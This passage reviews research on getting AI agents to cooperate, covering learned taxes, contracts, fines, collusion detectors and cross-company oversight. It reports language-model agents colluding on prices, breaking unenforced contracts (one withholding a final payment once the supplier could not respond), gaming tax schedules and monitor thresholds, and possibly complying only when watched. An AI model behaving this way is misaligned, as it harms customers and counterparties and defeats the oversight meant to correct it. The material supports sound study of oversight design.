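Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three games. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the one that names the lower price gains at the other's expense. In the public goods game, three players can contribute to a pot that grows by half. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds.

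Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, and players saw the last three rounds. For mediation and contracts, every player proposed a mediator or contract, and the group chose one by vote. The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

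| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection for high scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did well partly because a group needs only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation a player's best choice whatever the others did. Mediation came second largely because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator, even when doing so would have benefited them.

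Repetition achieved 77 per cent of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma and 89 per cent in the trust game, but only about a third in the traveller's dilemma and the three-player public goods game.

Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed every round. The models defected against 80 to 100 per cent of partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. In theory, seeing the records of a partner's earlier partners should help, since they show whether a defection was deserved, but scores were slightly lower when the models had them. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few defectors may have been enough to spoil the records of everyone who met them.

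The right-hand column comes from a simulation of what might happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best. Models with above-average scores became more common over 1,000 steps. This drove out the models that sometimes cooperated when there was no mechanism, but when there was one, it drove out the models that defected or misunderstood the rules, and cooperation became almost universal. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs, so goodwill does not explain the cooperation.

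However, the simulation was limited to selection among six general-purpose models. A competitor might train an agent specifically to exploit a mediator or find loopholes in contracts, a case Tewolde and colleagues leave for future work.

The ranking also depends on how the researchers set up the mechanisms. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested five mechanisms with six models on 1,535 games. Without a mechanism, the models chose the best outcome for the group 62 per cent of the time. A mediator raised this by 31 percentage points, the most of the five, while contracts raised it by 3, the least.

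### Taxes that a planner learns

Someone has to work out good terms for each of these mechanisms. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to train an AI system to do this. Agents in a simulated economy gathered wood and stone, traded and built houses. An AI planner set income tax rates at the start of each tax year, for ten years, and the simulation divided the revenue equally among the agents. The agents learned to maximise their own well-being, while the planner learned to maximise the whole group's.

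This kind of training is unstable because every change in the tax changes the rewards the agents learn from. Zheng and colleagues therefore exposed the agents to random taxes first and let the planner start learning only once the agents could respond sensibly to many rates.

In a simple economy where each agent makes one decision, the planner found nearly the same taxes as a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In the full simulation with four agents, the planner beat the formula by 8 per cent on one measure of welfare and by 12 per cent on another, which multiplies equality by productivity. With ten agents, the gains on these measures were 2 and 8.6 per cent respectively.

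An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), also tested a learned tax on people recruited online. In simulation, the tax had improved the balance between equality and productivity by 16 per cent over the alternatives. With people, it balanced the two only about as well as the Saez formula, but it did better on a measure of welfare that favours people with low incomes.

The agents also learned to game the planner's taxes. The planner charged high rates on middle incomes and lower rates on either side, so agents paid less if they earned little in one year and a lot in the next. Suppose the tax is 10 per cent on the first 40 coins, 60 per cent on the next 120 and 10 per cent on the rest. An agent that earns 125 coins in each of two years pays 110 in total. If it earns nothing in the first year and 250 in the second, it pays 85. The planner's taxes still outperformed the others, but *A Survey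 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that this advantage depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on agents responding only in ways the simulation allows.

A planner can also err by changing a tax too soon. Suppose the four agents in the resource game are taking 20 units each when the tax of 37.5 begins, and they adjust in small steps as before. After one step they take 16.25 units each, or 65 in total. A planner that looked only at that total would raise the tax, even though it was already right.

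*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that welfare was higher when taxes changed less often. A language model set taxes for 100 simulated workers, also played by a language model, with backgrounds and skills based on US census data. Welfare reached 62 per cent of the best achievable level when the tax changed every eight steps, 85 per cent when it changed every 64 and 90 per cent when it changed every 128. Waiting longer than that made no difference. The runs with frequent changes were also much shorter overall, so the workers had less time to learn, which may account for some of the gap.

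In *LOPT*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained a planner to set a separate tax and allowance for each agent in games with social dilemmas, and they report higher welfare than with earlier methods. They define an agent's externality as the fall in the group's total reward when that agent departs from the best joint action. This subtracts the agent's own gain from the harm to others, so a tax of that size can be too low to deter it. In the resource game, if one agent takes 20 units while the others take 12.5, it gains 225 and the others lose 281. The total falls by only 56, and a tax of 56 would not deter an agent that gains 225. However, the planner does not calculate this figure. It is trained to raise the group's reward, so it could still arrive at an adequate tax. To do so, it has to see the full state of the game and every agent's action.

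More recent work tries to reduce trial and error or widen what the designer can change. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), the designer learns a model of how different agents respond, so it can test incentives on the model before using them on the agents themselves. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), one AI system acts as a researcher that aims to maximise the group's welfare, while a second writes the agents' policies under instructions to maximise each agent's own reward. The researcher can influence the second system only by changing its prompts, feedback and software tools.

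### Contracts between learning agents

Christoffersen and colleagues had agents make contracts with each other, with no planner. One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept. The researchers fixed the form of the contract for each game and let the agents choose one number, such as the size of a payment.

In the game Cleanup, agents earn points by eating apples, which grow only if a nearby river is clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others and the apples stop growing. Under a contract, the other agents give points to whoever removes a piece of waste. Ordinary training often failed to find good contracts when four or eight agents played, because an agent cannot tell what a contract is worth until it has learned how everyone behaves under it. The researchers therefore trained the agents under random contracts first, then taught them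 which contracts to propose and accept. In the more complex games, agents trained this way did at least as well as a single program controlling them all, and often better, except in one two-agent game with little conflict to resolve.

Christoffersen and colleagues also proved that if agents can write detailed enough contracts, every equilibrium is the best outcome for the group. This result is stronger than the one in *CoopEval*, which leaves the bad equilibrium in place. The guarantee holds only if a single agent can propose contracts, and that agent can keep the whole gain. In the resource game, each of the other three agents would accept any contract that left it with at least the 400 it already earns, so the proposer could keep 2,500 − 1,200 = 1,300.

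### Agents that refuse to sign

The agents could adopt the tax on the shared resource as a contract, with each agent's payment divided among the other three. Each agent would earn 625 under it instead of 400, so each has a reason to sign if a single refusal cancels the deal. But if the other three would go ahead without the fourth, the fourth would take 42.5 units and earn about 1,806, while the three signers would take 5 units and earn about 213 each. Each agent would rather be the one that stays out. A voluntary contract therefore has to include everyone who can use the resource, which becomes harder as the number of agents grows.

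An agent that does well alone may also gain little from a contract. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had copies of six models play a board game in pairs. Players used a chip of the matching colour to enter each coloured square, and often needed chips that only their partner had. On some boards, one player could reach its goal alone but the other needed help. Contracts enforced by software raised the average score of the player that needed help by 68 per cent but did not significantly change its partner's. A better negotiator in the partner's position might have asked for a share of that gain.

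### Outsiders

People outside a contract can lose more than its signatories gain. If the four agents are firms, the same contract creates a cartel, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion. The firms would gain a total of 900, while their customers would lose 1,950. In principle, the customers could pay the firms 1,000 not to sign and still be better off, but each customer would prefer to let the others pay, which is another social dilemma.

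A designer who also counted the customers' welfare would need to subsidize the firms instead of taxing them. A subsidy of 25 per unit would lead each firm to sell 25 units, and the price would fall to zero, which in this example gives the best total outcome for everyone. The subsidy would cost 2,500, which someone would have to fund.

### Contracts that nobody enforces

In Christoffersen and colleagues' work, a contract directly changes the agents' rewards, so an agent cannot break it. Outside a simulation, somebody has to enforce the promised payments.

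Wyse and colleagues tested contracts between players on boards where neither could finish without the other's chips. Without a contract, players could promise to pay for each other's moves and then break the promise, and both reached their goals 61 per cent of the time. This rose to 79 per cent when software made the agreed payments. When the contract was in ordinary language and a separate model checked at each turn whether it covered a move, the figure was only 46 per cent.

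The contracts in ordinary language covered about as many squares as those in code, and neither kind covered all the chips the players needed. Players with a contract in ordinary language seemed to rely on it too much. They agreed to only half as many further trades, and when they turned one down, they usually said the contract already covered them.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when nobody enforces a contract. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol each played a supplier or a customer in an 11-week catering deal. Their partner was a program that kept to the contract unless the model broke it. The models were told to maximise their own gain, and they broke the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. They did so about as often when the contract was easy to keep.

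GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate as a customer. It typically withheld the last payment after all the food had arrived, when the supplier could no longer respond. Repetition protects a supplier only while another round is likely.

Telling the models not to break a contract first, or telling them they would deal with the same partner again, cut the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. It also reduced their gains, most of all for suppliers. An owner who profits when an agent breaks a contract therefore has little reason to give it such instructions, unless someone else can detect the breach and penalize it.

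## Watching and correcting the whole population

Penalties for breaking a contract work only if someone can detect the breach, and caps and taxes also require someone to measure what agents do. Population-level oversight begins with that measurement. An overseer tracks the combined behaviour of many agents and intervenes when it becomes harmful, even if no agent has broken a rule.

In the resource game, the overseer would measure the total take each round and count anything above 50 units as harmful. It would then either find out which agents took more than their share or treat all four alike. Next it would intervene, perhaps with a warning, a fine or a temporary ban. Once the total had fallen back to 50, it would lift the sanction to give agents a reason to return to good behaviour.

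People have long managed shared resources this way. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, notes that communities can sustain a common resource with monitoring, enforceable quotas and sanctions that start small and grow. Language models may need similar controls. The report cites GovSim, a set of simulated fisheries, pastures and pollution problems in which models with neutral instructions usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have sustained it.

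### How large a fine has to be

An agent that cares only about its own earnings will comply if the fine it expects is at least as large as what it would gain. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, write this condition as

p × S ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance that the overseer detects the conduct and acts, S is the resulting loss to the agent, and Δπ is the agent's gain from the conduct.

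In the resource game, an agent that leaves the optimum raises its earnings per round from 625 to about 976.6, a gain of 351.6. To deter this, the fine must be about 703 if the overseer detects half of all breaches. If it detects one in ten, the fine must be about 3,516, more than three times what the agent earns in that round.

A fine set as a share of earnings may therefore be too small to deter this agent. A single fine of 35 per cent would cost it about 342, which would not be enough even if detection were certain. A fine of 75 per cent deters it if the overseer detects at least 48 per cent of breaches, and a fine of 100 per cent deters it if the overseer detects at least 36 per cent.

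Suppose the overseer can measure only the total amount taken, and fines each of the four agents 703 whenever it detects overuse. If every agent starts by taking 12.5 units, none gains by taking more, because that would expose it to the fine. But if one agent takes 31.25 units anyway, each of the other three risks a fine of 703 in a round when it earns only 391.

The collective fine also doesn't get agents to take less if they already take 20 units each. No agent can bring the total down to 50 alone, because the other three take 60 between them. Each faces the same expected fine whatever it does, so all four keep taking 20 and are left with about 48 a round on average.

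Deterrence is even harder if the agents split one fine. Four agents would have to share a fine of about 2,813 for each to face 703. With 99 agents, it would have to be about 121,000, almost 50 times the most the resource can yield in a round. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) make the general point in *Norms at a Price* that sanctions for a bad outcome weaken as responsibility for it spreads over more contributors.

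### Fines and warnings in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested enforcement in the market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, the earlier experiment in which agents divided goods between them. It is a Cournot market, meaning that firms choose quantities and the total determines the price. Two firms sell the same two products. One firm can make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and its rival's costs are reversed. The price of each product is 100 minus half the number of units the two firms offer.

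The agents saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept notes but could not exchange messages. The researchers used three models, Grok-4 Fast, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and paired each with a copy of itself and with each of the others. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times under each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition.

In the first condition, nothing restrained the firms. In the second, their prompts contained a ban on coordinating output, dividing up the products or holding back supply, and a warning that someone might be monitoring them. The third condition had a detector and escalating sanctions.

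The detector applied fixed formulas to public market data and used no language model. It looked for firms that changed their output sharply in the same direction at the same time, and for firms whose outputs stayed unusually close for several rounds. It also measured concentration (the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product) and specialisation (how unevenly a firm splits its output between the two products).

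A firm first received a warning. If the problem continued, the firm paid fines of 35, then 75, then 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, the system suspended the firm for a fixed period, such as five rounds, and forced its output to zero. Two clean rounds in a row earned a credit that could lower a fine by one level. Every round, each firm's prompt described the firm's status, its rival's status and how to recover good standing.

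The researchers scored each run from 0, for no sign of collusion, to 4, for severe collusion.

| | No restraint | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The written ban had no consistent effect. It lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok agents but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents. The researchers chose the level of the fines in trial runs, then fixed every setting before collecting the runs in the table, so they did not tune the system to these results.

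The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it acted in 81 of the 90 runs. The threat alone was therefore not enough to deter the firms. The average of nearly five fines per run suggests that they adjusted after paying, or sometimes accepted the cost.

The fines may not be the only cause of the improvement, either. Each round, firms under enforcement also read a notice with instructions to spread their output across both products and the number of clean rounds they still needed. Testing the notices without fines would have separated the two effects.

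### Lower scores without lower prices

The collusion tiers are based on concentration and specialisation, which the detector also measured. A firm that followed the advice in its notices would therefore earn a better score whatever happened to its customers. Prices would have been an independent check, but the main results do not include them.

In this market's equilibrium under ordinary competition, each firm sells about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and customers pay about 63 for each product. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, agents in the original experiment often settled at roughly 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. The scoring system would put that outcome in the severe tier because each firm almost has a product to itself. Yet the firms would together sell 85 units of each product instead of about 73, and customers would pay 57.5 instead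 of about 63.

The profit figures raise the same doubt. In equilibrium, the two firms together would earn about 2,889 a round. Without restraint, they earned an average of 79,829 per run, which is only about 1,600 a round if the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the original experiment. The paper reports a "profit excess" of 26.6 for these runs, but this figure appears to come from comparing the profit for a whole run with the equilibrium profit for a single round. The experiment is good evidence that enforcement can change how agents divide a market when a written ban cannot, but weak evidence that customers gained.

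Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. How much this matters depends on the resource. Suppose the overseer in the resource game ignores any total up to 55 units to allow for measurement error. If the four agents reach that total, welfare falls only from 2,500 to 2,475. But if fish stocks collapse at a total of 54, the agents can destroy the fishery while every reading stays within the overseer's limit.

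### Damages, warnings and a new competitor

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) did measure prices, and it also found that financial penalties worked better than words. It tested three remedies on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the market that Fish and colleagues used.

The first remedy was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second was a penalty modelled on the damages that cartels pay. Each firm built up a liability while the price stayed above the competitive level, and the system deducted from the firm's profits that liability multiplied by the chance of detection, which rose with the price. The agents saw only their reduced profits, not the formula. The third was a new seller that charged random prices centred on the old competitive price of about 1.47.

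The table shows results for the instructions about protecting profit. The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| Random new seller | 1.33 | −0.37 |

The last index uses a different competitive price, about 1.38, because a third seller changes the market. Some of the price drop is therefore the ordinary effect of more competition. Garra also notes that prices below the competitive level are not necessarily a good target for a regulator.

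The damages had most of their effect at a modest cost to the firms. Late in the runs, they took less than 5 per cent of profit on average, because the penalty shrank as prices approached the competitive level. The design follows a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but a fixed fine does not.

The warning did better here than the written ban did in the Cournot market. The experiments used different models and measured different things, and Garra made only seven runs for each combination of remedy and instructions, so the size of each effect is uncertain. The damages formula also requires the regulator to know the competitive and monopoly prices, which tests for swap regret are meant to work without.

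Reading what the agents write cannot replace measuring the market. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) found across nine models that an agent's stated reasoning could closely match its behaviour while its prices stayed above the competitive level.

### Tracing responsibility through a network

An overseer that can identify which agents contributed to a harm does not have to fine every agent. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes a system that traces responsibility while the agents are running. It records their actions and messages in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and tests these records for lasting changes in behaviour. It then estimates which earlier actions influenced the harmful event and divides responsibility among the agents using a version of the Shapley value. It changes the rewards or policies of the agents with the largest shares,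 or slows their communications.

Alqithami tested the system in 87,480 simulated runs, mostly with up to 100 agents. It reduced the share of harmful interactions in 96 per cent of the 324 settings, while welfare hardly changed. But the median reduction was only 11.9 per cent, which would lower a rate of 20 per cent to about 17.6 per cent. The effects on inequality were mixed.

In the study, the system ranked the right agent first 97 per cent of the time, but that test included deliberately hostile agents, so there was a culprit to find. When four agents each take 20 units, an accurate system would assign each a quarter of the responsibility, and the overseer would again treat them all alike.

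The mathematical guarantee is also modest. Alqithami proves that if interventions make an adversary lose more than it gains, the long-run share of harmful interactions settles below 100 per cent, a condition that 99 per cent would satisfy. The system can also trace only harms that designers have already defined, such as inequality above a certain level.

### Training on the overseer's findings

Warnings and fines could also be used as training data. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest training agents to maximise profit after penalties, so that they learn to avoid whatever the overseer punishes. This would be another outcome-level objective, with sanctions as the measure of harm.

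This approach may achieve less than it seems to promise because, as Baum and colleagues point out, training can reward or penalise only behaviour that somebody scores. One agent might always respect a limit, while another respects it only where a breach might be noticed. If the two behave identically in every scored situation, training gives them the same reward and cannot favour the first. Scoring more situations narrows this gap but never closes it, because some situations always remain unscored. An agent may therefore learn that breaking a norm is penalised if someone notices, rather than that it must not break the norm.

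Baum and colleagues' argument is about what training can guarantee. They do not claim that trained agents usually comply only when watched, and they accept that a preference for simple policies could favour agents that always comply. The deterrence condition for a system of fines already assumes that agents comply because of the expected fine, but p must then be high wherever the agents work, not only where the overseer can easily look. Baum and colleagues expect a population's compliance to be limited by its least observed channel.

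They would instead make the harmful action impossible by building limits into the interfaces and resources that agents share. In the resource game, a gateway could refuse to release more than 50 units a round. The limit would hold however the agents were trained, although someone would have to decide how to divide the units. Fixed limits are much less useful against a misleading joint report, and Baum and colleagues accept that norms which need case-by-case judgement will still depend on oversight.

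### Who could act across companies

A company that runs every agent in a system can measure them all and switch them off. When several companies share a marketplace, its operator can look for synchronised price changes and suspend the sellers involved. Reid and colleagues point out that sellers usually gain from collusion, so the operator must make monitoring a condition of entry. An operator that earns a commission on each sale may be reluctant to do so.

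On the open internet, agents interact without a central operator. Each company sees only its own agents, so a pattern across thousands of them may be visible to no one. Reid and colleagues call this monitoring gap an unsolved coordination problem between organisations. Methods that combine partial data from volunteers are at an early stage, and no institution exists to run them. Even counting the participants is hard. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

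Financial markets offer a precedent for stopping a whole system at once. US stock exchanges pause all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent, they close for the day. These circuit breakers apply without anyone having to show that a trader did wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend similar ones for agents that share a resource. They would first slow the agents down and then, if necessary, pause them all.

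The precedent has limits. An exchange controls its own market, but a failure among agents can spread across many platforms. Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has brought the operators together, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it ordered a halt. A pause also suits a crash or an overloaded system better than high prices, because freezing prices would keep them high and suspending a seller would reduce competition. If one of the four firms had to stop selling, the price would rise from 20 to 25 even if the other three competed.

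Competition authorities can act across companies, but their main legal tool against price-fixing requires more than a high price. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies, so sellers that independently arrive at the same high price generally do not break it. An authority could measure the harm accurately and still have no case against agents that only read one another's public prices.

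Some US states have begun to legislate on pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. It also lets plaintiffs bring a case without evidence ruling out that the firms acted independently. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 restricts landlords' use of software that combines data from several landlords to recommend rents. These laws target competitors that rely on a common program or pool of data. They do not clearly cover two firms that each run their own agent, as in the experiments by Fish and colleagues.

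International work is at the stage of setting research priorities. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies and government safety institutes, called for ways to identify agents, monitor the providers of their computing power, and find effective points to intervene. They also asked companies to test for harms that emerge between agents that passed their individual tests. These recommendations give nobody the authority to stop a harmful population of agents.

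### False alarms and concentrated power

An overseer with that authority would sometimes use it wrongly. Suppose 20 of 1,000 markets are collusive, and a detector flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 18 collusive markets and 49 others, so almost three-quarters of its alarms are false. False alarms are likely if the detector relies on matching prices, which competition can also produce.

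False alarms weaken deterrence as well as punishing the innocent. If the overseer fines a compliant agent with probability f, compliance no longer avoids the whole expected fine, and the condition becomes

(p − f) × S ≥ Δπ.

With p at 0.5 and f at 0.1, the fine in the resource game must rise from about 703 to 879. Each compliant agent then loses an average of about 88 a round to fines and keeps 537, which is still more than the 400 it would earn without oversight. But if f exceeds about 0.195, the agents would be better off without the overseer, unless it returned the fines to them.

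In the Cournot experiment, the researchers dealt with this by making severe sanctions hard to impose. They set the detector to produce few false alarms, though this meant missing some early collusion, and the system refused 244 requests for suspension because the evidence had not lasted long enough. This caution does little harm when high prices last for months, but much more when a resource can collapse in a day.

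Oversight also concentrates power. An overseer of a whole market would hold data from every competitor and could exclude any of them. If the data leaked, it could help sellers coordinate. A mistake in the overseer's software would affect all the agents at once, much as a flaw in a shared model does.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues limit this power by publishing the complete list of permitted sanctions and the conditions for each, and recording every action in a log that nobody can rewrite. Firms can then check whether the overseer followed its own rules. Reid and colleagues, however, want to hide the triggers for circuit breakers from the agents, because an agent that knows a threshold can stay just below it. These aims conflict when a firm that wants to check the overseer also runs an agent that could exploit what the firm learns. An independent auditor could inspect the thresholds for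 the firms, but the firms would then have to trust the auditor.
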